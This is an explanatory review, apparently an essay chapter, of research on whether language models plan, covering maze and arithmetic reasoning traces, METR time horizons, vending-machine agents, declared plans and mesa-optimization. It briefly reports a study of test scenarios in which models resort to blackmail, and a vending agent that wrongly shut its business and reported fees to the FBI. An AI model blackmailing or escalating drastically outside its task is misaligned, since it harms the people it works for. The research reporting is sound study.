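The Countdown text looks like a search and seems to work like one. Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, showed that looking like a search is not enough. They used mazes and A*, the standard search method, which gives each square n a score:

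f(n) = g(n) + h(n)

Here g is the number of steps from the start and h is the distance to the goal if there were no walls. A square three steps from the start, and four columns and two rows from the goal, scores 3 + 6 = 9. A* always explores the square with the lowest score next.

The researchers trained networks with about 380 million parameters from scratch on 500,000 mazes of 30×30 squares. Some networks saw only each maze and its shortest path. Others also saw a record of A*'s search, which they learned to write before giving the path. For a third group, the researchers shuffled the records, so that each maze came with the search of an unrelated maze. They then tested the networks on 1,000 new mazes:

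| Training text | Correct paths | Valid search records among correct paths |
|---|---|---|
| Path only | 10.0% | – |
| Matching search records | 79.9% | 97.7% |
| Mismatched search records | 83.3% | 0% |

The last network wrote out a search of a different maze and then usually gave a correct path through the maze it was given. In smaller experiments, accuracy dipped when only some of the records were mismatched. Valmeekam and colleagues infer that the text's consistency matters more than its meaning.

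Reinforcement learning that rewarded correct paths did not make the written records more valid. The network trained on mismatched records reached 99.5% accuracy, but it still wrote no valid records. For a network trained on matching records of mazes with loops, accuracy rose from 56.2% to 89.1%, while the share of correct paths with a valid record fell from 81.1% to 43.4%.

The length of the written reasoning was also a poor guide to how hard the problem was. In a related test, a network trained on complicated mazes received 100 grids with no maze between start and goal. It solved five, and often wrote until it reached its length limit.

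Kambhampati and colleagues suggest thinking of such text as an addition to the prompt that training has found to be helpful. For a prompt T and added text A, all that matters is that

P(correct answer | T + A) > P(correct answer | T)

On this view, written reasoning doesn't have to make sense to a reader. It can be useful without being valid (correct for the problem) or faithful (a record of the computation that produced the answer). The maze results clearly show that reasoning can be useful without being valid. They are weaker evidence about faithfulness, because an invalid step can still accurately record a mistake in the computation. The −10 in the Countdown example may be such a step.

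### How much the mazes prove

Mazes may not require written search. *Transformers Can Navigate Mazes With Multi-Step Prediction* (2024) describes a network with 8 million parameters that learned to predict several steps of the path instead of only the next token. It solved 85.5% of 30×30 mazes without any search record, compared with 13.3% for a larger network trained on next-token prediction. The path-only networks may therefore have failed because next-token training gave them a poor signal, as in the star graphs. Records of the wrong maze could have helped just by teaching the network how mazes work.

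Valmeekam and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B, an existing language model, on 50,000 mazes:

| Training text | Mazes like those in training | Mazes with long corridors | Open caves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path only | 99.7% | 78.2% | 61.5% |
| Matching search records | 100.0% | 99.3% | 53.4% |
| Mismatched search records | 98.0% | 76.6% | 38.1% |

The paper describes these results as largely consistent with the others, but the main effect is missing. Mismatched records were no better than no records, and in the caves they were much worse. Matching records helped a lot in the long corridors. Qwen may have seen maze problems before, which would explain its high path-only score.

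Meaning mattered even more in a later study with Kambhampati among its authors. Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, trained small networks on artificial school mathematics. A typical problem asks how many organs there are in a salt marsh, given facts about manatees and their organs, so each result depends on earlier ones. Training covered problems with up to 15 operations:

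| Training text | Accuracy, 15 operations | Accuracy, 20 operations |
|---|---|---|
| Correct steps | 98.8% | 83.3% |
| First 30% of sentences scrambled | 74.9% | 43.5% |
| No steps | 24.7% | 18.0% |
| Steps from another problem | 19.9% | 16.5% |

Always answering zero would score about 15%. The network that wrote steps from other problems got nearly everything right up to four operations, so it must have been solving those problems internally. At 15 operations it did slightly worse than a network that wrote no steps. This fits the limit on how many dependent steps one forward pass can complete. Scrambled steps still helped, perhaps because they contained the right names and numbers and their last sentences were intact.

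Even the network trained on correct steps became less reliable on problems longer than those in training. At 23 operations, 31.6% of its correct answers came after invalid steps. More than half of those invalid sequences had no errors in form or arithmetic, and the mistake could be found only by comparing them with the original problem.

These networks are small, handle only one kind of task and learned to copy text that researchers had chosen. They prove that a correct answer doesn't guarantee meaningful reasoning. They can't show how often a frontier model gives correct answers without meaningful reasoning, because such a model was trained on vast amounts of human explanation and developed its own written reasoning through reinforcement learning. Puduppully and colleagues reject extrapolating directly to such models for similar reasons. Outsiders have trouble checking how often this happens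 in frontier models, since OpenAI, Google and Anthropic don't show the raw reasoning of their main models.

### Replacing one sentence at a time

Researchers can still run causal tests on open reasoning models. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, studied a 14-billion-parameter model that had learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's outputs. They took 20 of its solutions to hard mathematics problems, averaging 144 sentences each. At each sentence they had the model continue 100 times from that sentence and 100 times from the point just before it, where it could write something else. They kept the replacements that differed in meaning and measured how far the final answers shifted:

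importance = Σ p(a) log [p(a) ÷ q(a)]

Here p(a) is the share of continuations that end in answer a when the sentence is replaced with a different one, and q(a) is the share when the original sentence is kept. The sentences that mattered most usually stated a plan or backtracked from an earlier idea. Sentences that carried out calculations mattered less, because the earlier plan had often made them inevitable.

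One problem was to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model first calculated 20, from five digits of four bits each, and its chance of reaching the right answer fell over the next few sentences. Sentence 13 introduced a plan to convert the number to decimal, and the chance rose sharply. The conversion gave 419,430, which has 19 binary digits. The model then flagged the conflict with 20, rechecked its work and traced the extra digit to a leading zero.

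This is good evidence that some sentences steer the solution, although 20 solutions from one model are a small sample. Other sentences may have little effect. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, used resampling on test scenarios in which models resort to blackmail, and found that sentences about self-preservation had little effect on whether the model did so. They also found that inserting hand-edited sentences had small and unstable effects compared with letting the model write the alternatives, so tests that rely on such edits may underestimate how much the text matters.

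How much a model's answer depends on its written reasoning also varies by task. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, cut a small model's reasoning short at every point and measured how much its final answer depended on the rest. During reinforcement learning on 40 tasks, this dependence fell in 19 of them, including several that involved manipulating a grid of numbers, but it rose in Countdown.

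Yu and colleagues then repeated the training without written reasoning. On tasks where the reasoning had been both vague and unimportant, the model did about as well without it. On the other tasks, it did better with reasoning, by an average of 18 percentage points. The written reasoning was therefore often unnecessary on tasks that the model could learn to answer directly.

### Exploring or wandering

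Even when the written reasoning contains a search, the search may be poor. Lu, Xu and Kankanhalli (2025), in *Reasoning LLMs are Wandering Solution Explorers*, found that reasoning models often took invalid steps, repeated earlier exploration and drew conclusions their exploration did not support. The models could look competent on simple problems but do much worse on harder ones.

In Countdown, four numbers allow 24 orders, 64 choices of operations and 5 ways to place the brackets, or 7,680 expressions that use all four. If exactly one reached the target, a search that tried each expression once would find it after about 3,840 attempts on average. A solver that chose at random and kept no record of earlier attempts would need 7,680 on average, and could never establish that a puzzle had no solution.

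Overlooking options causes a steeper decline because the risk of missing the right one compounds over a long path, as the risk of a mistake does in the Tower of Hanoi.

Longer reasoning partly makes up for unsystematic exploration. *Escaping the Verifier* (2025) reports that a 1.5-billion-parameter model got better at Countdown when it reasoned for longer, even at twice the length allowed in training. GPT-5's roundabout solutions to the 8-puzzle are consistent with this. But Lu and colleagues' study predates GPT-5, and there seems to be no equally direct study of how systematically the newest models explore.

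### Search, support or extra computation

Written reasoning could help a model plan in three ways, and they predict different results when researchers change the text.

If the model searches for a solution by writing out candidates, removing or replacing them should change its answer. Countdown fits this explanation best, because the model writes out its attempts and their results, and its answer depends on them.

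*The text supports the network's internal computation.* A sentence can set a direction or store a result while the network does much of the calculation internally. If so, incomplete or scrambled text could still help, as it did in the school problems, but text from another problem should be of little use in a long calculation.

One possible explanation is that the written reasoning mostly gives the model extra computation, in which case its content should hardly matter. The mismatched-maze results come closest to supporting this, although better training could also explain them. The failure of placeholder tokens in Countdown is evidence against it as a general explanation.

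Reasoning models wrote plans of several hundred steps for competition problems. These plans probably depend on the first two, since a plan that long is far too much for one forward pass, and Gemini 3.1 Pro could write valid plans even when the names in the problems were meaningless. Nobody seems to have tested this by replacing sentences in the reasoning behind those plans.

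## Simulated businesses and day-long tasks: planning when the world answers back

Running a shop or repairing a large program is much less orderly than solving a block puzzle. The planner lacks some facts, learns others only by acting, and may find halfway through that the goal has changed.

An action can have several possible results, and the planner sees only an observation o, such as an email or an error message, instead of the full state s. A fixed list of actions is rarely enough in such a world. The planner needs a rule π that picks each action from everything it has seen and done so far:

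aₜ = π(o₁, a₁, o₂, a₂, …, oₜ)

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop. The model chooses an action, the software carries it out, and the result is added to the text the model reads next. On a long job, this history grows longer than the model can read at once, so the agent has to keep notes. It can then keep following a plan only if it writes the plan down and looks it up at the right time.

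### A simulated vending machine

In *Vending-Bench*, Backlund and Petersson (2025) of Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, had language models run a simulated vending machine. They kept every sub-task simple so that failures would mostly be due to the length of the job.

The agent starts with $500 and pays a $2 daily fee. It can look up products, email suppliers, and check its stock and bank balance. A second model follows the agent's instructions to do the "physical" work of filling the machine, setting prices and collecting cash. The agent can read only the latest 30,000 tokens of its history, but it has a notepad and a searchable store for anything older. A run can last 2,000 messages and use more than 20 million tokens. It ends early if the agent can't pay the fee for ten days in a row. The score is the agent's net worth, which is its cash plus the value of its unsold stock.

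The job requires a little planning. If the machine sells ten cans a day and a delivery takes four days, the agent should reorder when 40 cans are left. An agent that reorders only when the machine is empty loses four days of sales each time.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with $2,218 on average over five runs, compared with $844 for the one person who tried it once. But Claude's worst run ended at $476, less than it had started with, and every model had runs that went badly wrong. In one, Claude assumed an order had arrived when it hadn't, failed to stock the machine, and decided to close the business. The simulation kept charging the daily fee, so Claude reported the charges to the FBI as a cybercrime. Waiting and checking the stock again would probably have solved the problem.

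Backlund and Petersson found no clear link between when these breakdowns happened and when the history became too long for the model to read in full, so forgetting wasn't the obvious cause. The first mistake was often small, such as misreading a delivery date, but the models rarely recovered from it.

According to *AutoVend* (2026), a newer vending-machine simulation, Andon Labs has since extended the test to a simulated year in Vending-Bench 2 and added an Arena where several agents compete, each running one machine. *AutoVend* also notes that a final result reveals little about why an agent succeeded. An agent could end with a high balance by forecasting demand or by reordering whatever has just sold out.

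### How METR measures a time horizon

The best-known measure of long tasks comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, timed people with relevant expertise on a range of tasks, mostly in software, and then gave the same tasks to AI agents. For each model they fitted a curve relating its success to the time a person needs. One way to write such a curve is

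odds of success = (h ÷ t)^β

where t is the human time for a task and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon is h. When t equals h, the odds are even, so the model succeeds half the time.

An 80% success rate means odds of 4 to 1, so if β is 1, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon. Claude Mythos Preview came close to this ratio in spring 2026, with a horizon of about 16 hours at 50% and about 4 hours at 80%, according to figures in Marcus's *Misplaced panic over AI progress* and Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. Marcus objected that a 50% success rate is a low bar and doesn't measure reliability at all.

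In January 2026 METR (2026) recalculated the horizons of several models on a larger set of tasks:

| Model | Time horizon | Range of uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 4 minutes | 2 to 7 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 hour 46 minutes |
| o3 | 2 hours | 1 hour 14 minutes to 3 hours 21 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 3 hours 34 minutes | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 3 to 12 hours |

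Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the leading model in METR's original study of March 2025, which found that time horizons were doubling about every seven months. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that by November 2026 the best public models had reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks. They found that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months.

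The figures are uncertain, especially for long tasks. The January set had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only five of them and estimated the times for the rest. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives a range of 5 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. Changing the set of tasks raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55% and lowered the estimate for one version of GPT-4 by 57%. Even so, the growth from a few minutes to about a day is much larger than any of these errors.

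### Why a 27-hour task is not a 27-hour plan

The 27 hours measure how long a person would work, not how far ahead anyone has to plan. A programmer with a job of that size writes part of the program, runs it, reads the error message and changes something, rather than deciding every step at the start. An agent can do the same, using each test result to decide whether to go on.

Checking helps here for the same reason as in the Tower of Hanoi. For a model that gets each step right with probability p and never corrects an error, *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* gives the number of steps at which the chance of success falls to 50%:

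H ≈ ln 0.5 ÷ ln p

If p is 90%, H is less than 7 steps. If the model can test each step and try it up to three times, the chance that all three tries fail is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%. Each step then succeeds 99.9% of the time, and H rises to 693 steps, even though the model still fails on 10% of tries and looks no further ahead. This calculation assumes that tests catch every error, tries are independent and a failed try does no damage.

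The formula also means that halving a small error rate roughly doubles H. METR's rapid doublings could therefore come from better execution and correction, without any increase in how far ahead models plan. METR's 2025 summary of its study partly supports this reading, since it describes agents as struggling more with stringing actions together than with the skills needed for single steps.

METR's tasks suit this way of working. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes METR's own list of how they differ from real work: a program can score every task, no other agents are involved, few tasks require careful use of a limited resource, and few punish mistakes. A model can therefore usually recover from a bad move.

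Models do worse on tasks that can't be checked automatically. METR's November update included some such tasks, as Newsroom America reported in *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results show weak judgment, which may have little to do with planning, but an agent that can't tell good work from bad can't correct itself.

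Figures from inside AI companies are also lower. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. The agents' success rate therefore probably falls to 50% at tasks of around two hours. Naam calculates that agents reach 80% success on tasks of only about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google, and says that estimates based on benchmarks are more than 30 times too long.

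Part of this gap comes from how the two sides measure time. METR's times are for a generally skilled person, and Naam notes that a specialist might be up to ten times faster. A job that takes an OpenAI researcher two hours could take METR's testers much longer. OpenAI's researchers may also have given agents some tasks that were ambiguous or impossible. The gap is too large to ignore, but it doesn't show that the agents lack long plans.

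### Execution when the plan is supplied

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues) removed planning from the task. Models were given a dictionary that assigned five-letter words numbers between −99 and 99. Each turn, the prompt named a word, and the model looked up its number and added it to a running total. If "grape" is 12 and "chair" is −30, the total after both is −18. The model doesn't have to choose anything, so a wrong total is a failure of execution.

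Nearly all the models got the first turn right. Without written reasoning, however, even Qwen3-32B, the best of the first group tested, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without an error. Larger models completed more turns before making an error, although the smaller ones could also do each step.

The researchers showed that one error makes the next more likely by rewriting the history so that a chosen share of the model's earlier answers was wrong, then measuring its accuracy at turn 100. Very large standard models were still almost always right then if the history was perfect, but they did worse the more errors it contained. A standard model learns to continue text in the style of what came before, including its mistakes.

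Qwen3's reasoning models didn't show the effect even when every earlier answer was wrong, perhaps because their written reasoning didn't refer back to those answers. Reinforcement learning may also have trained them to produce a correct result instead of a likely continuation. Either trait would help an agent on a long task. A similar effect might explain why some vending agents never recovered from a misread delivery, but the comparison is loose because their histories also contained real setbacks.

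Written reasoning also let models do far more in one turn. DeepSeek-V3 couldn't reliably add more than six numbers without it. With it, GPT-5 added 2,176 with at least 80% accuracy, compared with 432 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Adding a list of numbers is much easier than real work, because the order doesn't matter and nothing unexpected happens. But the experiment shows that a model's horizon can grow a lot without its planning improving.

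### Plans that agents declare and then abandon

If an agent succeeds because it plans ahead, it should follow its plan. Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, tested this with household chores in a text-based simulation, two sets of website tasks, and repairs to real software. They used the open models DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3.6-35B and Gemma-4-26B.

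Each model first wrote a plan, then worked in an ordinary agent loop, choosing one action at a time with the plan in its prompt. A program checked whether the agent had carried out all the planned steps in order, allowing other actions in between. On the chores, the software repairs and one set of website tasks, 12% to 45% of runs passed this check, depending on the model. Agents followed longer plans less often. In the household simulation, they followed 37% to 50% of plans with four or five steps, 5% to 21% of those with six or seven, and almost none that were longer.

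An agent is sometimes right to depart from its plan. If it planned to look for a mug in the cupboard and then sees it on the table, it should skip the cupboard. The check would count that as a failure. The check is also unreliable, since its agreement with two human judges was only 0.31 and 0.34 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The judges agreed with each other barely more (0.35), so even people find it hard to say whether an agent followed its plan.

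The success rates are more informative. Oota and colleagues compared the ordinary loop with software that forced the agent to work in a particular way. These are the results for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, with WebArena as the website test:

| Method | Household | Software | Websites |
|---|---|---|---|
| No plan | 44.0% | 38.4% | 45.5% |
| Own plan in the prompt | 48.0% | 36.0% | 47.2% |
| Fixed plan, enforced | 55.6% | 37.2% | 37.2% |
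| Plan revised after each step | 63.3% | 39.5% | 38.9% |
| Subgoals given to separate workers | 84.0% | 44.2% | 53.7% |
| Several plans carried out, best result kept | 91.8% | 40.0% | 58.0% |

Having its own plan in the prompt made little difference to the agent. The same was true of the other two models, whose success rates changed by less than five percentage points on every set of tasks. When another language model graded the household plans, the grades were only weakly correlated with the agent's success, never more strongly than 0.18. Most plans received high grades, so there was little variation to correlate with success. But DeepSeek's plans averaged 2.84 out of 3 in the ordinary loop, and the agent still failed more than half the time.

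Enforced structure helped much more, particularly on long tasks. Dividing a job into subgoals is a form of planning ahead, and it gave the best results on software for all three models. The last method in the table is closer to trial and error, because the agent carries out each plan in the simulation before another model judges which result is best. Extra attempts explain only part of its advantage. When the researchers ran the agent three times without a plan and let the same judge choose, it still did 12 to 38 percentage points worse on household tasks. But the method requires resetting the simulation between attempts.

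### Planning ahead or correcting quickly

The comparison between fixed and revised plans comes closest to separating foresight from correction. DeepSeek did better with revision on all three kinds of task in the table, by 8 percentage points on household chores and about 2 on the others. Revision also helped Qwen and Gemma on the chores, but on software they did 6 to 8 points better with a fixed plan. Revision helps when the agent learns something useful from each step, but it also gives a weaker model more chances to abandon a good plan. The experiment underestimates how much agents depend on feedback, because even an agent with a fixed plan can make small corrections within each step.

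Planning inside the network contributes little by itself. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* finds that GPT-5.5, without written reasoning, reaches 50% success on questions that take people about three minutes. This horizon has doubled only about once a year. The questions differ from METR's software tasks, so the two horizons aren't directly comparable, but the choice of tasks probably doesn't explain a gap between minutes and many hours. Most of the longer horizon must depend on written reasoning, notes, tools and feedback. Written reasoning can include both planning and correction, so we can't tell from this result how much each contributes.

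Current evidence suggests that agents roughly divide day-long tasks into parts, but succeed mainly by making short plans, checking the results and revising often. A more direct test would give agents the same long tasks with and without the ability to run their code, but no one seems to have done this for METR's longest tasks.

An agent can rely on correcting its errors quickly only if they show up early and can be undone. A shop owner who orders the wrong stock for the summer may not find out until the money is spent, and would have to wait until the next summer to try again. Success on tasks with fast, reliable tests is therefore weak evidence that an agent can do jobs like this.

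## Search, learned shortcut or recalled template: comparing the cases

Agents on day-long tasks get by with short plans and frequent corrections, but their success rates don't show how they arrive at each short plan. Most of the other cases leave a similar gap. The last column of this table gives the explanations that the evidence excludes:

| Case | Location of the plan | Reach | Main evidence | What it rules out |
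|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disguised block puzzles | Written reasoning | Up to 16 steps in the main set | Scores after renaming | Recall that depends on familiar words |
| Rhyming couplets | Network | About eight tokens | Interventions on the planned word or sound | Recall of a finished couplet |
| Path-finding in one pass | Network | 7 steps in GPT-5.4, about 20 in a small specialised network | Accuracy on new random graphs | Recall of stored answers; in the small network, also a shortcut |
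| Chess and Sokoban | Network | Up to 7 moves in chess, about 50 steps in Sokoban | Interventions on future moves and routes | Recall; in Sokoban, probably also a shortcut |
| Tower of Hanoi | Written answer | About 100 moves before the first error, with ten disks | Scores and the position of the first error | None of the three |
| Competition problems | Written reasoning | Several hundred steps | Valid plans, with and without meaningful names | Recall of complete plans |
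| Mazes and Countdown | Written reasoning in Countdown, unclear in mazes | Two or three operations in Countdown | Changes to the text or the network | Recall and shortcuts as the whole story in Countdown; written search in the mismatched mazes |
| Businesses and day-long tasks | Written reasoning, notes, files and test results | Up to 27 hours of human work, in short stretches | Success with and without a plan | None of the three |

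The best evidence of search comes from the Countdown model, the Sokoban agent and a six-layer path-finding network. All three are small systems, each trained on one kind of puzzle. Frontier models write much longer plans, but outsiders can't examine their internal activity, so the evidence about them is mostly test scores.

### What each test can show

Renaming tests whether a model depends on familiar words, but the model could still recognise a puzzle from its rules alone and apply a known recipe. In *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems*, Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues (2026) went beyond renaming by rewriting block puzzles as abstract edits to a graph, in which the table becomes a root node and each tower a branch. Gemini 3 Pro still solved large problems, although it began to fail at about 90 goal blocks and failed consistently beyond 150. They take this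 as evidence against memorised stacking tricks, but the graph version has exactly the same structure as the block version, so a recipe for one also works for the other.

A stronger test of recall uses problems with a new structure. Belcamino, Attolino and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization Gap in LLM Planning*, trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on solved problems from ten competition domains. It wrote valid plans for 82.9% of new problems from those domains and for none of the 500 problems from two other domains. Extra training that rewarded plans accepted by VAL didn't help with the unseen domains. These results are consistent with recall of domain-specific patterns, at least in a very small model. The test is harder to apply to a frontier model, because outsiders don't know its training data and so can't be sure that a structure is new to it.

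The amount of reasoning a model does can indicate whether it is searching. If each state offers three actions, an unguided search may have to examine 243 sequences to find a five-step plan and 59,049 to find a ten-step one, whereas following a recipe takes about the same effort for every step. Bohnet and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Pro used about 47 tokens of reasoning per step of the shortest plan, regardless of that plan's length. They conclude that the model simulates the problem step by step, and they describe this as a search. But the constant rate fits following a recipe at least as well. It is evidence against a broad, unguided search, but not against a search guided well enough that it rarely tries a wrong branch.

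Token counts also depend on things other than search. Corrêa and colleagues found that Gemini 3.1 Pro reasoned for much longer when they disguised the names in a problem, sometimes reaching its limit of 65,536 tokens. Renaming doesn't change the number of possible plans, so the extra tokens must have another cause, such as keeping track of meaningless names.

Needlessly long plans can reveal a template. One of the PlanBench tasks that Valmeekam and colleagues designed looks for them directly, by giving every action a cost in minutes and asking for the cheapest plan. Bohnet and colleagues varied the puzzle instead. When they put two goal blocks in each tower instead of one, Gemini 3 Pro still solved about 58% of the problems, but the share it solved with a shortest plan fell from 21% to 10%. Its valid plans were typically 25% to 35% longer than necessary. The model seems to have a good recipe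 for separate towers that works less well when two goals share a tower. (The paper also describes the model as tracking the shortest possible plans with near-perfect precision, which is hard to reconcile with the 21%.)

Plan length can mislead about whether a planner searched or followed a recipe. A clumsy search can produce long plans, as GPT-5's detours in the 8-puzzle suggest, and a simple recipe can produce short ones. In *Linear time near-optimal planning in the blocks world*, Slaney and Thiebaux (1996) tested simple methods that can handle ten thousand blocks in a second. In the worst case these methods need twice as many moves as the shortest plan, but on average they came much closer to it. They also conjectured that on very large problems the simplest of these methods might do as well on average as an optimal one.

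When a model writes out its search, a program can sometimes replay and check it. *Heterogeneous Strategy Learning in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) does this for puzzles about converting one set of resources into another. It counts an answer as fully correct only if both the written search and the final plan pass the check, because a correct plan can follow an invalid search. The method requires a model that writes in a strict notation, and even a valid written search may not be what produced the answer.

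Intervening on a model's representation of a goal gives the most direct evidence that the goal guides earlier steps. It doesn't show whether the model compared that goal, or the route to it, with alternatives. It also requires access to the network and tools for interpreting it. Hanna and Ameisen had such tools for Qwen-3 models with up to 14 billion parameters, and note that this kind of work is still rare above 8 billion. They suggest extending the method to hidden goals by tracing the causes of a broad action, such as a refusal or a suggestion, instead of a single word.

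### Putting every block on the table

Corrêa and colleagues report that Gemini 3.1 Pro often solves block puzzles by the familiar method of putting every block on the table and rebuilding, but they don't give a frequency. The model solved 34 of their 45 ordinary block puzzles and 31 of the disguised ones, compared with 29 for the planning program that did best overall.

The recipe works so well because block puzzles have no dead ends. In *On the complexity of blocks-world planning*, Gupta and Nau (1992) showed that it solves any solvable puzzle with m blocks in at most 2m moves. For the largest competition puzzle, with 477 blocks, that is at most 954 moves, or 1,908 steps if picking up and putting down count separately. Finding the shortest plan is hard. Gupta and Nau traced the difficulty to deadlocks, in which blocks are in each other's way and the solver has to decide which to set aside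 first.

The recipe can take far more steps than necessary. The smallest problem in Bohnet and colleagues' hardest set has 50 blocks in six towers and a single goal, to put block 3 on block 16. Seven blocks sit above block 3 and three above block 16. Moving those ten to the table and then stacking block 3 takes 22 steps. Putting all the blocks on the table first would bring the total to 90. This example contradicts Stechly and colleagues' claim that the recipe never takes more than twice as many steps as the shortest plan. Gupta and Nau proved that limit for a different method, which leaves correctly placed blocks alone.

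Gemini 3 Pro, the version before 3.1, found the 22-step plan. According to the published summary of its reasoning, it listed the blocks above each target, cleared only those and then checked the order of the steps. So the Gemini models probably have more than one method, and which one they use may depend on the prompt. Bohnet and colleagues included in their prompt a block puzzle solved with a shortest plan, whereas Corrêa and colleagues took their examples from other domains and accepted any valid plan.

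The tests suggest that Gemini 3.1 Pro used a recalled template. Its score barely fell after renaming, but it identified the disguised puzzles as Blocksworld, so the template was still available. The puzzles were new instances of a decades-old structure. The model's habit of taking every tower apart is also a sign of a template. Nobody outside Google can intervene on its internal activity to learn more.

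However, a model using the recipe still has to work out which block is on top. The prompt lists the facts in scrambled order, so the model has to chain them together (block 37 is on block 14, which is on block 15, and so on), then keep track of the changes for hundreds of steps. GPT-4 couldn't do this reliably even when the recipe was in its prompt. Stechly and colleagues tested it on puzzles in which every block starts on the table and the goal is a single tower. Demonstrating the recipe raised its score from 3.8% to 51.3%, but accuracy fell as the towers grew. Since the recipe works on every solvable puzzle, Gemini's 11 failures on the ordinary ones must also come from carrying it out badly or not using it.

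Recipes like this could account for hundreds of solved problems across the competition's eight domains. In Spanner, the worker can pick up every spanner. In Miconic, the lift can deliver one passenger at a time, and in Childsnack, a cook can make the sandwiches for children with allergies first. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 problems, 159 of them in these three domains and Blocksworld.

In *Learning How to Search for Plans with Exponentially Less Space*, Drexler, Fritzsche and colleagues (2026) had a language model write one set of rules for each domain, which a program then followed with very little search. The rules solved 1,709 of 1,890 test problems, more than the planner LAMA. Many of the problems came from the same competition track that Corrêa and colleagues used, so a high competition score is possible without much search while solving the problems.

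Sokoban is a better test for search because, according to *Learning to Search and Searching to Learn for Generalization in Planning* (2026), a compact, nearly perfect set of rules for it is hard or impossible to learn. The newer Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 40 more problems than GPT-5 overall, but both models solved 15 of the 45 Sokoban problems. This suggests that Gemini's advantage comes mainly from better recipes or better execution. But the planning programs solved only 17 to 22 of the Sokoban problems, so Gemini's low score doesn't show that it can't search.

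### Why mixtures are likely

Pure search takes too much computation on large problems, and a template alone fails when the details don't fit. Combining the two avoids much of both problems. Drexler and colleagues' rules show one way to do this. Most of the rules never require a second try, but a special "choose" rule picks an object and lets the program go back and try another if the first fails. Gemini's block plans may combine a recalled outline with lookups and checks in a similar way.

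The answer can also depend on the scale of analysis. Each connection in the Sokoban agent's network applies a simple learned rule, but the competition between routes across the whole board looks much more like search. *clarifying mesa optimization*, a discussion on the AI Alignment Forum, includes the prediction that advanced systems will mostly use a complicated stack of rules of thumb with elements of cleaner search methods. Hanna and Ameisen's finding that small models learn to plan case by case fits this prediction.

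### Whether the distinction matters

On one view, only performance on new problems counts. Someone who needs a delivery schedule wants it to be valid, however the model found it. Corrêa and colleagues come close to this view when they write that the question of whether language models can plan is being settled, and that it is more productive to ask what to build with them. The confusion over what counts as search gives this view some support. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues concluded with low confidence that their Sokoban agent did not search. A year later, they presented the same network as proof that training can produce an agent that pursues a goal by internal planning.

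*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) argues that a system's internal method matters. It defines an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possible outputs or plans for those that score well on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle effectively, but it isn't an optimizer, because its designer did the searching. The paper calls a network a mesa-optimizer if training has made the network itself an optimizer.

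This possibility raises two concerns. Training might produce a powerful search that nobody intended, and that search might lead to extreme actions. The search might also pursue a different objective from the one the developers rewarded. Suppose an agent is trained to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. It could have learned to seek doors or to seek red things, and either would earn full reward in training. In a maze with blue doors and other red objects, an agent that had learned to seek red things would navigate competently to those objects instead of the doors.

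Hubinger and colleagues also offer a simple model of when training will favour search. They measure optimization in bits, where each bit halves the number of remaining options. Training supplies P bits and has to prepare the system for N situations that each need a different response. Building a search that contributes x bits whenever the system acts uses up f(x) of the training. The total available in each situation is then

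(P − f(x)) ÷ N + x

Suppose a model faces N kinds of task and each bit of search it learns uses up c bits of training. Adding a bit of search then gains 1 bit per task and loses c ÷ N, so search is worthwhile once N is larger than c. Varied tasks therefore favour search, and language models face an enormous variety. Hubinger and colleagues add that search is easier to learn if a system can store intermediate results, which reasoning models can do in their text. Pressure to answer quickly instead favours rules learned in advance.

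The argument depends on a link between search and coherent goals, but it leaves open whether search is necessary or sufficient for such goals. A network with no search could also learn the rule "move towards red". The distinctive danger of search is that it makes an agent more competent. An agent that searches could get past unfamiliar obstacles to reach the red object, while one following a simple rule might get stuck against a wall.

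Defenders of the performance view can reply that this difference would show up as soon as someone tested the agents on new mazes. The disagreement is then about prediction. If internal search matters, knowing how a system works should help researchers predict its behaviour in untested situations better than its scores alone would. Among systems with equal scores, those that search should improve more with extra time, and should replan the whole route when someone changes the goal represented inside them. If the performance view is right, systems that do equally well on a wide enough range of new problems should also behave alike elsewhere, whatever their internal method.

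The Sokoban agent provides a small piece of evidence for the internal view. Taufeeque and colleagues knew that it favours whichever route connects first, so they could make it take the longer of two routes. This weakness would not have been apparent from its high success rate.

Gemini's block puzzles allow a similar test. Gupta and Nau point out that if only a limited number of blocks fit on the table, the usual method of putting every block there no longer works, but a different method can still find a valid plan easily. A model that depends on the usual method should do much worse under this limit, while one that can search or devise a new method should adapt. There seem to be no published results for a frontier model.

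## How much planning a takeover would need

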